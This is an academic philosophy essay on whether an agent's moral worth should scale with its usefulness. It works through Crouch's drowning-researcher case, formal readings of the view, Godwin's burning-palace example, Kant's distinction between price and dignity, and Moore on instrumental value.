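# Whether an agent's moral value should scale with its capacity to promote good outcomes

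## What it means for an agent to have value

Some agents can do far more good than others. According to the scaling view, an agent's moral value rises with its capacity to promote good outcomes. This view bears on who should get a scarce hospital bed, how humans may treat animals, and what beings far more capable than humans could permissibly do to us. Philosophers have argued over versions of it since the eighteenth century, when William Godwin asked which of two people one should rescue from a burning palace.

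*Giving priority to good people*, a post by Will Crouch on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, presents a modern case that shows how the word "value" can obscure distinctions. A passer-by can save only one of two drowning strangers, who are the same age and have the same life expectancy. One is a medical researcher on the verge of a breakthrough that will save tens of thousands of lives. The other works on a factory line and will have comparatively little effect on society. Crouch concludes that the passer-by should save the researcher.

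Crouch held that the researcher's life and the factory worker's are equally valuable in themselves. He would rescue the researcher because she will go on to save thousands of other people. Others might make the same choice for reasons that conflict with his and with each other's. One person might think that the researcher's interests weigh more than the factory worker's, so that even her headaches matter more than his. Another might think that a human being's worth simply consists in what he or she contributes.

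### Intrinsic value, instrumental value and moral status

Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because it brings about other valuable things. Money is the standard example of something with only instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. Eventually we reach something that we can only say "just is" good, and that thing has intrinsic value. Christine Korsgaard has argued for a finer division. A person can have both kinds of value. The researcher is instrumentally valuable as the source of a cure, and she may also matter for her own sake, in which case she would still matter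 if the cure failed.

Moral status concerns whether a being's interests matter for its own sake, and how strongly they matter. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an animal as having moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. According to *Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations rest on its interests. A painting can be precious and a car can be extremely useful, but neither has moral status, because things cannot go well or badly for them.

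How much moral status protects a being depends on the moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that one ought always to do whatever would have the best outcome. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by total well-being, counting everyone's equally. For a utilitarian, a being has moral status when its well-being counts toward that total. Most other philosophers who use the term mean something stronger, namely that we can have reasons to respect the being even when ignoring those reasons would increase total well-being.

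Having more reason to save one being than another does not show that it has higher status, though people often infer this. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan both hold, on different grounds, that death is not very bad for most animals but is very bad for an ordinary adult human, so each sees much more reason to save a human than a rabbit. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status explains, the difference in what the human and the rabbit stand to lose could account for this on its own, even if they had the same status. (McMahan thinks they don't, for other reasons.) Similarly, the fact that thousands of other lives depend on the researcher's is enough to explain why a rescuer would choose her.

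Goodness of character should also be set aside, because being a good person is different from doing a lot of good. Hurka's *Value Theory* treats virtue as a distinct intrinsic good, which consists in having the right attitudes to other goods and evils, such as wanting other people's happiness for its own sake. A kind person with no means of helping anyone still has this good in full, and a researcher who cares only about prizes may lack it and still cure a disease. The title of Crouch's post blurs this distinction, but his argument concerns people who will do good. It would also apply to an unpleasant researcher, as long as her unpleasantness harmed other people less than her cure helped them.

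### Three readings of the scaling view

A little notation makes it easier to keep the possible meanings of "worth more" apart. Let *w* be the good in the agent's own life if the agent survives, *s* the agent's net effect on everyone else, and *m* a weight that rises with the agent's capacity to do good. The scaling view then has three readings, each with its own measure of what is at stake in saving the agent:

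- **Priority reading:** *w* + *s*. There is more reason to preserve agents who will do more good.
- **Status reading:** (*m* × *w*) + *s*. More capable agents have interests that count for more. (Some versions give them stronger rights instead, which a sum like this cannot represent.)
- **Usefulness-only reading:** *s*. An agent's value consists entirely in what it contributes.

Suppose A is the researcher, B is the factory worker, and C is a happy person who depends on others and takes slightly more from them than he gives back. All three have equally good lives ahead of them. The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody can measure lives in units like these. In the status column, *m* is 2 for A and 1 for B and C.

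| Agent | *w* | *s* | Priority | Status | Usefulness-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| C | 40 | -10 | 30 | 30 | -10 |

The order is the same in every column, which is a large part of why people confuse the readings. We can't tell which reading someone holds just from their ranking A above B above C.

The readings differ in how they treat C. On the priority reading, C's rescue is worth 30, so if he is the only person in the water, there is good reason to pull him out. On the usefulness-only reading, his survival counts as a loss of 10, so a rescuer who could save him without sacrificing anything, with nobody else in danger, would have a reason to leave him there. Making C twice as happy would not change this, because *w* is not in the formula. The priority reading always counts what C's life is worth to him, though it also subtracts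 10 for his dependence, so he would lose out to somebody equally happy who was no burden on others.

To isolate the effect of *m*, suppose A is no more useful than B from now on. Her results are already in print, and she will contribute only as much as B will, although her abilities are intact. Her *s* drops to 5. A and B now score 45 each on the priority reading and 5 each on the usefulness-only reading. On the status reading A still leads by 85 to 45, even though favouring her brings no extra benefit to third parties. The multiplier would also apply to matters other than survival. If A and B had equally painful headaches and there was only one pill, *m* = 2 would make A's relief count double, even if the headache had no effect on her work.

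The formulas also differ in how many ordinary people one exceptional person can outweigh. On the priority reading, A (100) outweighs two people like B (90) but not three (135). With *m* = 2, she also outweighs three. On the usefulness-only reading, she outweighs eleven, and twelve equal her. I think the priority result is the most instructive, because even this mildest version of the view implies that a rescuer should let two people drown to save one.

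The other two formulas are special cases of the status formula, which becomes *w* + *s* if *m* is 1 for everyone and *s* if *m* is 0 for everyone. If C's interests get a quarter of the normal weight, the value of his rescue is zero (0.25 × 40 - 10 = 0), and below a quarter it counts as a loss. So anyone who discounts the interests of less capable beings steeply enough ends up treating them much as the usefulness-only reading would. People who believe in degrees of moral status disagree about whether *m* rises with every increase in the relevant capacity (the scalar conception) or stays flat above some minimum (the threshold view). On the threshold view, A and B have the same *m* however gifted A is, but someone who holds this view can still accept the priority reading.

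The figure for *s* involves a lot of guesswork. Nobody knows in advance what A will achieve, so her 60 has to be an expected value, such as a one-in-ten chance of a result worth 600. Several readers of Practical Ethics objected that such forecasts are too uncertain to act on. Crouch replied that a rescuer needs only probabilities and a value for each outcome. That is right, but it doesn't explain how to get the probabilities. The figure also has to be a counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens with A and what would have happened without her. If a rival laboratory would publish the same cure a month later, A's survival adds only a month of the cure's benefits. Another reader pointed out that the factory worker's labour helps to pay for the research, so the two people's figures are not independent.

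By adding *w* to the total, the priority reading also assumes that whatever is good for the agent is good without qualification. But one can accept that good health is good for a villain and still coherently deny that it is a good thing that the villain is healthy. Utilitarians make the same assumption when they add up what is good for each person.

### Rescuing, withdrawing and killing

Suppose the priority figures are correct, so that saving A is worth 100 and saving B is worth 45. The doctor's choice could still take three different forms with the same figures. If A and B arrive at a hospital together when one ventilator is free, the doctor chooses whom to rescue. If B is already on the ventilator when A arrives, the doctor can save A only by withdrawing aid already given to B. If B is healthy and A needs B's heart, the doctor can save A only by killing B.

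A ranking of value matters most in choosing whom to rescue, because one of the two will die whatever the doctor does, and neither has a prior claim to the machine. Even so, the doctor needs a further principle, such as consequentialism, to get from "saving A would do more good" to "I must save A". Without consequentialism, other reasons can compete with the ranking. For example, B may be the doctor's son, or fairness may favour giving two patients who would benefit equally an equal chance. The figures 100 and 45 do not determine how much such reasons weigh against a cure for thousands.

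Killing also raises the question of whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* covers at length, both thought it is. They held that people have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and that the negative rights are generally stronger. Quinn defended this by arguing that if others may kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, he has no real say over his own body, which in effect belongs to the community. B's say over B's own body is supposed to override calculations like comparing 100 with 45.

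This position is compatible with the ranking. Hurka describes a view on which life has intrinsic value and we have a duty to preserve it, but a separate and stronger duty not to destroy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) similarly suggests that a life might have a higher value when someone is going to take it than when someone is going to preserve it, so that killing one person to save one is never acceptable but killing one to save some larger number is. If the good gained had to be ten times the good destroyed, for example, taking B's heart would require a gain of 450, but A offers only 100.

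Rejecting the scaling view does not make B safe either. Valuing every life equally stops him from being sacrificed to save one person who is more useful, but not to save two people, however useful they are. If B's organs would save two people and there were no other harms, a consequentialist who ignores *s* and values every life at 40 would compare 80 with 40 and conclude that the surgeon should operate.

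Withdrawing aid is harder to classify as killing or letting die. In a case that Samuel Rickless discusses, a doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others, and most people see this as letting the patient die. In a case of McMahan's, a person jumps from a burning building, a firefighter sets up a net, and the jumper's enemy pulls it away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper, although in both cases someone removes a barrier to death. On McMahan's account, withdrawing aid counts as letting die only if the person withdrawing it also provided it, and the aid either needs continued effort or has not yet taken effect. By that test, a doctor who unplugs B from a ventilator that she provided and has to keep running lets him die, while a relative of A's who sneaks into the ward and does the same kills him. Some other philosophers class all such withdrawals as doing harm, some class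 them all as allowing harm, and some put them in a separate category.

Many medical ethicists hold that if it is permissible to withhold a treatment, it is also permissible to withdraw it, other things being equal. Justice Everywhere's *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent* contains an objection that applies well to B. If the hospital gave him the ventilator by a fair procedure, unplugging him overturns a decision in his favour, whereas refusing him a ventilator at the outset usually does not. The objection leaves open that saving more lives might sometimes justify overturning that decision, but it gives B a claim that does not depend on his *w* or his *s*.

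McMahan defended the distinction between killing and letting die against several objections in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), but suspected that the intuitions behind it are less well grounded than one might wish. If an agent must either kill one person or let two die, he asked, can the way she acts on that one occasion matter more than all the extra life that is lost? Quinn would answer that the one person's authority over his own body is at stake, as well as the agent's manner of acting. Someone who finds that answer unconvincing has a much weaker case against ranking A over B, and for them it matters a great deal which of the three formulas is correct.

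## Godwin's burning palace and Kant's distinction between price and dignity

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the founding work of philosophical anarchism, William Godwin asks what individuals owe one another. He imagines a burning palace from which only one of two people can be saved. One is François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who has just conceived *Telemachus*, a novel of moral instruction. The other is his servant. Godwin thought that justice requires us to save Fénelon, even if the servant is our own parent.

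Eight years earlier, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant had argued that every person has a worth that nobody can exchange for anything else. This seems to rule out comparing the worth of the archbishop and the servant, as Godwin's answer does, but it is less clear whether it also rules out saving the archbishop.

### Two grounds for saving Fénelon

The servant changes between editions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) says that the first edition has a chambermaid who turns out to be the rescuer's mother, and that the parent is a father from the second edition on. The Shelley-Godwin Archive's *Political Justice* dates the second edition to November 1795 and the third to December 1797. In the later text of the chapter "Of Justice", the servant is a valet, and Godwin asks us to suppose that he is our brother, father or benefactor.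 Scholars explain the change of sex in several ways, but Robert Lamb, in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* (2006), finds the same basic argument in all three editions.

Godwin gives two reasons for preferring Fénelon to his valet. The first, the happiness ground, concerns Fénelon himself. Godwin argues that a man is worth more than a beast because his higher faculties make him capable of "a more refined and genuine happiness", and that the archbishop is worth more than the valet for the same reason. The second, the benefit ground, is that *Telemachus* will cure thousands of readers of some error or vice and the unhappiness it brings, and that each of those readers will go on to improve other people.

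The benefit ground is the priority reading of the scaling view. In the notation used earlier, Fénelon has a very large *s*, and this would be a reason to save him even if his own life were no better than the valet's. The benefit ground also depends on when the fire breaks out, which Godwin sets after Fénelon has thought of the book but before he has written it. If the manuscript were already at the printer's and Fénelon were not going to write any more books, most of the benefit ground would disappear.

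The happiness ground is harder to classify. When Godwin says that one man is "of more worth and importance" than another, he seems to hold the status reading, on which Fénelon's interests get a higher multiplier *m*. But he explains this greater worth by saying that Fénelon can enjoy better things, which might mean only that Fénelon's life has more good in it, a higher *w*. Only a higher *m* would also give Fénelon's headaches priority over the valet's equally painful ones. Godwin never discusses a case like that, so we can't tell from the passage about the fire which he meant.

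Strictly speaking, the happiness ground is separate from doing good, since a hermit might be capable of very refined happiness and never help anyone. Godwin connects the two through his theory of pleasure, which *Was William Godwin a Utilitarian?* (Lamb 2009) sets out in detail. Godwin ranks four kinds of life. At the bottom is a manual labourer, who eats, sleeps and has few ideas, though Godwin allows that he is "happier than a stone". Above him comes a rich man devoted to luxury and amusement, then a man of taste and learning, and at the top a man of benevolence, whose greatest pleasure is other people's happiness. On this ranking, the people who care most about doing good also enjoy the best kind of happiness, so the two grounds will tend to favour the same people.

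This ranking seems to me the weakest part of Godwin's case. We know only the valet's job. He could be thoughtful and generous, in which case the happiness ground would give us little or no reason to leave him behind. The benefit ground needs only the much weaker assumption that the valet isn't about to do anything as valuable as writing *Telemachus*.

### Moral worth and importance to the general weal

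Godwin separates the two grounds but soon combines them, concluding that we should look to a neighbour's "moral worth, and his importance to the general weal, as the only standard" of how to treat him. These are two standards, though, and they can conflict. A kind person with no money, talent or influence has a lot of moral worth but little importance to the general weal (the general good), while a vain and spiteful author may have great importance but little moral worth. Godwin does not say which of them to save.

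He makes the problem worse by insisting that people earn respect for the disposition of their minds, rather than for their external acts taken separately. On that view, the kind person deserves as much respect as an equally well-disposed benefactor of thousands. But if we choose whom to save by the benefit they bring, we should still save the benefactor.

Lamb thinks that the happiness ground is really about desert, and that we should save Fénelon to reward his virtue, whatever the consequences. He points out that Godwin introduces the book's benefits as "another ground of preference". Since that ground is plainly consequentialist, Lamb infers that the one before it can't be. This doesn't follow, because what Fénelon would enjoy (*w*) and what his readers would gain (*s*) are different things, and a consequentialist counts both. The timing of the fire also fits badly with desert, because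 Fénelon hasn't yet written *Telemachus*. If we were rewarding him for the book, we should be keener to save him once he had written it. He might deserve rescue for his earlier conduct, but Godwin doesn't mention any.

The next chapter, *Of the Equality of Mankind*, offers better evidence for Lamb's reading. Godwin argues there that human beings share a common nature, feel similar pleasures and pains, and should all come under one unalterable rule of justice. He adds that the treatment people are entitled to "is to be measured by their merits and their virtues", and that this kind of inequality is friendly to equality. Lamb takes this to mean that rewarding virtue is part of treating people equally. Yet Godwin defends the practice there partly because it encourages everybody to imitate excellence, which is a good consequence. As Lamb acknowledges, Godwin writes elsewhere in *Political Justice*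 that "there is no such thing as desert". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry disagrees with Lamb about the fire case, holding that Godwin values some people more if and only if they contribute more to the general good.

Godwin wanted to remove arbitrary distinctions of birth and give everyone the same opportunities, so he was not defending the archbishop's rank. By his reasoning, an archbishop with a coarse mind and no book to write would have no claim to be rescued before a valet who was writing one.

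### The servant's duty to die

Godwin draws three conclusions that many readers have found harder to accept than the rescue itself.

Godwin says that the valet ought to choose to die, and that if the valet could decide who gets out, saving himself would be a breach of justice. He thinks anyone who could promote the general good more by dying than by living should be content to die, including Fénelon, if somebody still more useful were trapped with him. Godwin thought such cases would be rare, because a person can usually do more good in twenty years than in one.

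Godwin thinks family ties make no difference either. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", he asks, that it should overturn an impartial judgment? My father may be a fool or a liar, and he is no better for being mine. Godwin also rejects the reply that I owe my father gratitude for bringing me up. He argues that a kindness deserves esteem because it shows good will, and it shows the same amount whether I or a stranger received it. If you and I each prefer our own benefactor, we can't both be right about which of them is better.

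Godwin does allow two reasons for favouring people we know. We often have better evidence of a friend's worth than of a stranger's, and he accepts that this will frequently oblige us to prefer the friend. He also accepts that, while society distributes help so haphazardly, it ordinarily makes sense for people to provide for their own families first. Neither reason would save the valet, because we know what Fénelon is about to write and a fire is not an ordinary case.

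The third conclusion is the most general. Godwin writes, "I hold my person as a trust in behalf of mankind", meaning that I must use my talents, strength, time and property to produce as much good as possible, and may not spend a shilling on a whim. If a neighbour needs ten pounds that I can spare, and nobody could use it better, he has a right to it, so giving it to him is not a favour.

The usefulness-only reading does not fit Godwin, although this makes a person sound like a tool held on mankind's behalf. He asks whether I should neglect the means of my own existence for the general good and answers no, "for I am myself a part of the whole". My happiness counts toward the total along with everybody else's, so *w* stays in the formula.

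Godwin's example of the ten pounds suggests that no one may force the valet to do his duty. Godwin says that the neighbour's right to the money is complete in a "passive sense", but that he has no right to go and take it. If the same is true of lives, the valet may owe Fénelon his place on the stairs without Fénelon being entitled to drag him off them. Godwin also treats it as obvious that society could never make it my duty to assassinate my neighbour.

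### Samuel Parr's attack and Godwin's reply

Godwin later recalled that no one tried to refute the book for more than four years. Then opinion in Britain turned against the French Revolution and against him. His fullest reply was to Samuel Parr, a clergyman he knew, who preached the Spital Sermon before the Lord Mayor of London on 15 April 1800. Parr attacked universal philanthropy, the doctrine that we should be guided by the good of mankind as a whole. As Godwin quotes him, Parr warned that the doctrine could disguise insensibility "where other men feel" and negligence where others do visible though limited good. Parr considered the fire case imaginary and extreme, and thought it wrong to have drawn attention to it.

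In *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), Godwin conceded, as he had in print in 1799, that he had been too dismissive of the private affections, meaning love of family and friends. He thought a parent should look after a child out of love, without first working out what is best for mankind. But he distinguished the motive of an action from the criterion for judging it virtuous. Love can be the right motive, though the criterion is still whether the action produces the most good.

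He then returned to the fire and made three points about a rescuer who finds that the valet is his father.

- If the rescuer saves his father, few people will blame him severely, even if he has done the wrong thing. His love for his father is a feeling that will lead him to do a great deal of good over his life.
- That love may even change which action is right. The value of saving Fénelon has to be set against the value of a habit of affection, which violating it might damage.
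- A rescuer who saves Fénelon need not be a cold calculator. He should act from a passionate love of Fénelon's excellence and of the millions whom Fénelon will benefit.

Godwin concedes the most with his point about habit, because it makes the answer depend on how much more useful one man is than the other. If the valet were my father and Fénelon only slightly more useful, saving my father might do more good. Godwin leaves the calculation open. Scholars disagree about how much of his original view survived. Lamb reports that Peter Singer, Leslie Cannold and Helga Kuhse find only a "muted impartialism" in the revisions, whereas Lamb finds Godwin still firmly committed to impartiality in 1801. Lamb seems right about the criterion, because Godwin also says that affection for a parent or child must never encroach on an important public good.

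Sydney Smith reviewed the reply in the first volume of the *Edinburgh Review* (*Review of Thoughts Occasioned by the Perusal of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon*). He welcomed Godwin's retreat from the principle that general utility should be the immediate motive of our actions, though that retreat concerned only motives. The dispute also does little for the valet, since an argument from family affection protects him only if he is the rescuer's father. Much of the later literature on impartiality concerns the same question of family ties, and Singer, Cannold and Kuhse (1995), in *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics*, conclude that the modern debate adds little to the earlier one.

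Godwin also decided that Fénelon was a poor example, because the benefits of a book are too remote to move people. He wished that he had used Brutus, the founder of the Roman republic, who put his own sons to death for conspiring against it, or Napoleon Bonaparte, on the assumption that only Bonaparte could save France from both despotism and anarchy. He thought nearly everyone would have found it right to have "sacrificed any life" rather than lose such a man. But Brutus had his sons killed, while someone who carries Fénelon out of the fire only leaves the valet to die. Godwin moves from leaving a person to die to sacrificing him without noting the difference, which is the danger raised in the sacrifice objection. This move is hard to reconcile with what he had written about assassinating one's neighbour.

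### Was Godwin a utilitarian?

Philosophers usually cite Godwin as an extreme utilitarian, and plenty of evidence supports this. He wrote that pleasure and pain are the whole subject of moral enquiry, and that morality is "nothing else but a calculation of consequences". He thought we should keep promises only because doing so tends to promote welfare.

Others read Godwin as a perfectionist, someone who thinks the good to be promoted is the development of human excellence. F. E. L. Priestley, who edited *Political Justice* in 1946, argued that writers of Godwin's generation could hardly avoid the language of utility, and that Godwin's ranking of pleasures overturns the utilitarian scheme. Mark Philp's *Godwin's Political Justice* (1986) traces his views to Rational Dissent, the Protestant tradition in which he trained as a minister. Philp argues that Godwin's pleasures of wisdom can't be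 described apart from wisdom itself, so Godwin really values a state of the understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly objects that if developing the intellect both produces the general good and constitutes it, then Godwin has no separate end for his means to serve, and his theory isn't consequentialist.

Lamb replies that a utilitarian need not think all pleasures are equally good. John Stuart Mill ranked intellectual pleasures above bodily ones and is still considered a utilitarian. I find this convincing as far as the ranking of pleasures goes. The objection about means and ends is also weaker than it looks, because one person's wisdom can be a means to another's. Fénelon's writing of the book is a separate event from his readers' improvement, even if they gain the same kind of wisdom he already has.

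A utilitarian and a perfectionist would both save Fénelon from the fire, the utilitarian because his readers will gain happiness and the perfectionist because they will gain wisdom and virtue. The perfectionist might even put more weight on Fénelon's own capacity for happiness, since it concerns the quality of his mind.

Philp emphasises a principle that could matter more to the valet, the right of private judgment. Godwin held that people act morally only when they act on their own understanding, and that we should improve others by reasoning with them, not by using authority over them. If this right is a real constraint, we may tell the valet that he ought to die for Fénelon, but we may not force him to. If it is only a rule that usually has good effects, a large enough benefit could override it. Godwin gives both kinds of argument for the right.

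### Price, dignity and the good will

Kant instead starts by asking what could have worth whether or not anyone wants it. The things we want are valuable only if we want them, and he thinks the same is true of mere things in general. But each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, and does so on the same rational ground as every other. Kant concludes that rational nature is an end in itself for everyone.

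Kant distinguishes price from dignity when he describes the kingdom of ends, an ideal community in which all rational beings make the moral laws they live under. Everything in that community has either a price or a dignity. If something has a price, we can replace it with an equivalent. Something has dignity if it is above all price and so has no equivalent.

Kant says that skill and diligence in work have a market price, and that wit and lively imagination have a "fancy price", which is what we would give for the pleasure they bring. In Godwin's palace, the valet's skill at his job therefore has a price, and so does the archbishop's skill at writing novels. The household could hire another valet, and readers could perhaps find another improving book, but nobody can replace either man with an equivalent.

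Dignity rests on autonomy, which for Kant is a rational being's capacity to give itself the moral law and act on it. How much good the person brings about is irrelevant. Kant makes this point at the beginning of the *Groundwork*. If a person with a good will tried as hard as possible but achieved nothing, through bad luck or a lack of natural gifts, Kant says the will would still shine like a jewel. Its usefulness or fruitlessness could neither add to nor reduce its worth. In our notation, *s* could fall to zero without any loss of dignity.

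Kant attributes dignity to morality, and to humanity insofar as it is capable of morality. If the capacity is enough, the archbishop and the valet have equal dignity, as they would on what philosophers now call a threshold view. If only an actual good will is enough, a wicked person might lack dignity. The first interpretation fits better with Kant's claim that every rational being is an end in itself. But on either interpretation, being useful doesn't raise anyone's dignity, so Kant rejects both the status reading and the usefulness-only reading.

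### Would Kant let us save Fénelon?

Kant states this idea in practical form as the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" allows Fénelon to use his valet as a means to lay out his clothes every morning, provided the valet has agreed to the work and can leave it. Kant's example of a violation is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep. The lender can't share the purpose he is being made to serve.

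A rescuer who carries Fénelon out and leaves the valet doesn't use the valet for anything. If the valet had been away, the rescuer would have saved Fénelon in the same way and more easily. So the ban on using people merely as means doesn't forbid this rescue. Critics bring the same ban against doctors who favour useful patients, and their objection may fail for the same reason.

Kant says the formula also requires us to help others with their ends, because we do not fully treat people as ends if we merely refrain from harming them. The rescuer therefore has a reason to help both men, but he can help only one. The duty to help leaves room for judgment about whom to help and how, and the *Groundwork* contains no rule for choosing between two people in equal danger.

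Kant's distinction between price and dignity allows the rescuer to save Fénelon, but not on the grounds that an archbishop's life is worth more than a valet's. I think he could say instead that he did it for the readers, who are also ends in themselves and whom the book will help. I don't think this puts a price on the valet, because the rescuer isn't giving him up in exchange for a book. He has to leave one person behind whatever he does, and the book gives him a reason to choose when the worth of the two men gives him none. Kant does not make this argument himself, and a Kantian could reasonably prefer to toss a coin, but the distinction doesn't require it.

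The same argument wouldn't work if there were two valets in one room and Fénelon in another. The book would then have to make up for the loss of an additional person, so a rescuer who chose Fénelon would be treating a benefit with a price as equivalent to a person, who has no price. Kant's view conflicts with the priority reading here, because on that reading a sufficiently useful person outweighs two others. But if no person has an equivalent, it isn't obvious why saving two valets should be better than saving one archbishop. Most people think it is, and Kant's remarks about dignity don't explain why.

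Kant is also more permissive than Godwin about family. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he allows us to limit our general love of our neighbour by love of our parents, so the pronoun "my" can make a moral difference. He also doesn't hold that the valet must die for the better man. He condemns killing oneself to escape misery, and in the same work he leaves open whether it is wrong to go to a certain death to save one's country. He thinks we have a duty to develop our talents, so he agrees with Godwin that we may not simply waste our lives, but he doesn't conclude that we hold our lives in trust for whoever could make the best use of them.

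The disagreement is sharpest if we change the fire slightly. Suppose the floor has burned through, and the rescuer can reach Fénelon only by throwing the valet across the gap and walking over him. Kant would forbid this, however many readers would benefit from *Telemachus*, because the rescuer would be using the valet's body for a purpose to which the valet has not agreed.

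## Whether worth can consist only in usefulness, from Moore in 1903 to the present

Godwin and Kant both rejected the view that a person's worth consists only in usefulness. Godwin counted his own happiness as part of the general good, and Kant thought that usefulness could not add to anybody's dignity. But someone could disagree with both and hold that people are worth only what they contribute. Whether that position makes sense depends on what it is to be good as a means, which G. E. Moore tried to define in 1903.

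### Good as a means and good in itself

Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) is a founding work of analytic moral philosophy. In its opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he complains that people use the same words, "such and such a thing is good", to make two different judgments. They may mean that the thing is good in itself, that is, that it has intrinsic value. Or they may mean that it is good as a means, which is to claim both that it will have a certain effect and that this effect will be good in itself.

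On this definition, something is good as a means only if it leads to something good in itself (or, we might add, prevents something bad in itself, as aspirin does). So anyone who says that people are valuable only as means has to say what people are a means to.

Moore also thought that something good in itself is good whenever it occurs, whereas judgments about what is good as a means are rarely true everywhere. The same action has different effects in different circumstances, so an action that usually did good in one century may usually do harm in another. If worth consisted only in usefulness, a person's worth would vary in the same way. A specialist in a rare disease would lose most of her worth on the day another team eradicated it, although her skills and her concern for her patients would not have changed.

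Moore warned against assuming that whatever is necessary must have intrinsic value. This mistake is easy to make about people. If two hundred passengers will die unless the pilot survives, the pilot is indispensable, but we can't infer from this how much she matters for her own sake.

### Two agents who are valuable only to each other

Near the beginning of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our choosing would go on without end and our desire would be empty. We can make the same argument about people. Suppose a nurse is valuable only because she keeps a teacher healthy, and the teacher is valuable only because he educates an engineer. If the engineer's value also lies only in what she does for someone else, we still haven't found anything that makes the nurse valuable. Because the number of people is limited, we will eventually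 come back to someone we have already counted.

The smallest circle has two people in it. Suppose a doctor and a cook live alone on an island. She keeps him healthy, he keeps her fed, and neither of them affects anyone else. Let *d* be the doctor's value and *k* the cook's. The table shows what follows from three assumptions about where their value comes from. (The island and its numbers are purely illustrative, and come from neither Aristotle nor Moore.)

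| Assumption | Equations | Doctor | Cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is worth half as much as the other | *d* = *k*/2 and *k* = *d*/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each is worth exactly as much as the other | *d* = *k* and *k* = *d* | any number | the same number |
| As in the top row, but the cook also has 10 units of value in himself | *d* = *k*/2 and *k* = 10 + *d*/2 | about 6.7 | about 13.3 |

In the top row, the doctor is worth half as much as the cook, who is worth half as much as the doctor. The doctor is therefore worth a quarter of her own value, so that value must be zero. In the middle row, the equations hold whether each person is worth 5, 5,000 or minus 5, and no fact about the island could determine which is right. The bottom row has a definite answer because some of the cook's value doesn't come from the doctor. Substituting one equation into the other gives *d* = 5 + *d*/4, so *d* is 20/3 and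 *k* is 40/3.

Adding 6.7 and 13.3 to get 20 units of value on the island counts the same value more than once. The cook's 10 units give the doctor 5, which give the cook another 2.5, which give the doctor another 1.25, and so on. These amounts add up to 20, but only the original 10 are valuable in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic and extrinsic value makes the general point that derivative value adds nothing to the value in the world. We would lose nothing if we could reach the same good while skipping some of the steps, and on the usefulness-only reading, every person is such a step.

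When people's worth depends on each other's in a circle, adding some intrinsic value doesn't always give a solution, either. If the doctor were worth exactly as much as the cook, and the cook were worth 10 more than the doctor, the equations would have no solution. The sensible method is to work out how much each person contributes to whatever is good in itself and count that good once, which avoids the circle.

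Aristotle was worried about a series that never ends. If each generation in an endless line has value only because it serves the next, and is worth half as much as the next, their values could be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but they could also be 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on. The values don't have to be zero, as they do when two people are each worth half as much as the other, but nothing determines what they are.

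Someone might reply that the doctor and the cook are valuable together because the household they form is good. If so, the household is good in itself, and the value of each member no longer depends only on the other.

### Whose good counts as a contribution

The formula for the usefulness-only reading has a related problem. In the drowning case, the medical researcher scored 60 for her effect on other people (*s*) and nothing for the good in her own life (*w*). That 60 consists largely of the good in the longer and better lives her patients will have. But if one of those patients is drowning and we assess his value, the good in his life counts as his own *w*, which the formula ignores. His happiness would therefore add to the researcher's value but not to his own.

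It is hard to see what could justify this, since how good a life is doesn't depend on whose rescue we are considering. One response is to count everyone's *w*, including that of the person in the water, which turns the usefulness-only reading into the priority reading. Another is to stop counting anybody's well-being for its own sake and measure contributions to some other goal.

The choice of goal makes a large difference. One example is the happy, dependent person C, whose life contains 40 units of good and who leaves others 10 units worse off.

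- If the goal is total happiness, C contributes 40 by being happy himself, and saving him is worth 30. The priority reading gave the same answer.
- If the goal is knowledge, C contributes nothing unless he discovers or teaches something, however happy he is.
- If the goal is to have as many clay pots as possible, C is worth less than any competent potter, and so is the researcher.

All three goals stop the regress, pots as effectively as happiness. The regress argument therefore shows that if anything is valuable, something must matter for its own sake, but it doesn't show that persons do. A ranking of people by their contribution to a goal can be no better justified than the goal. Even if we could measure contributions to the stock of pots precisely, we would have no reason to save the potter first unless we had a reason to want the pots.

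*Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value* (Darwall 2003) helps to explain why no measurement could supply that reason. Darwall compares goals with truth. The truth of a claim plainly bears on whether we should believe it. But if we describe a goal in purely factual terms, without saying that it is good or that we ought to aim at it, we can always ask whether we should pursue it. We can ask this even if we know that someone will add a thousand pages to the stock of knowledge or make a thousand people happy, though in the second case most of us think the answer is obvious.

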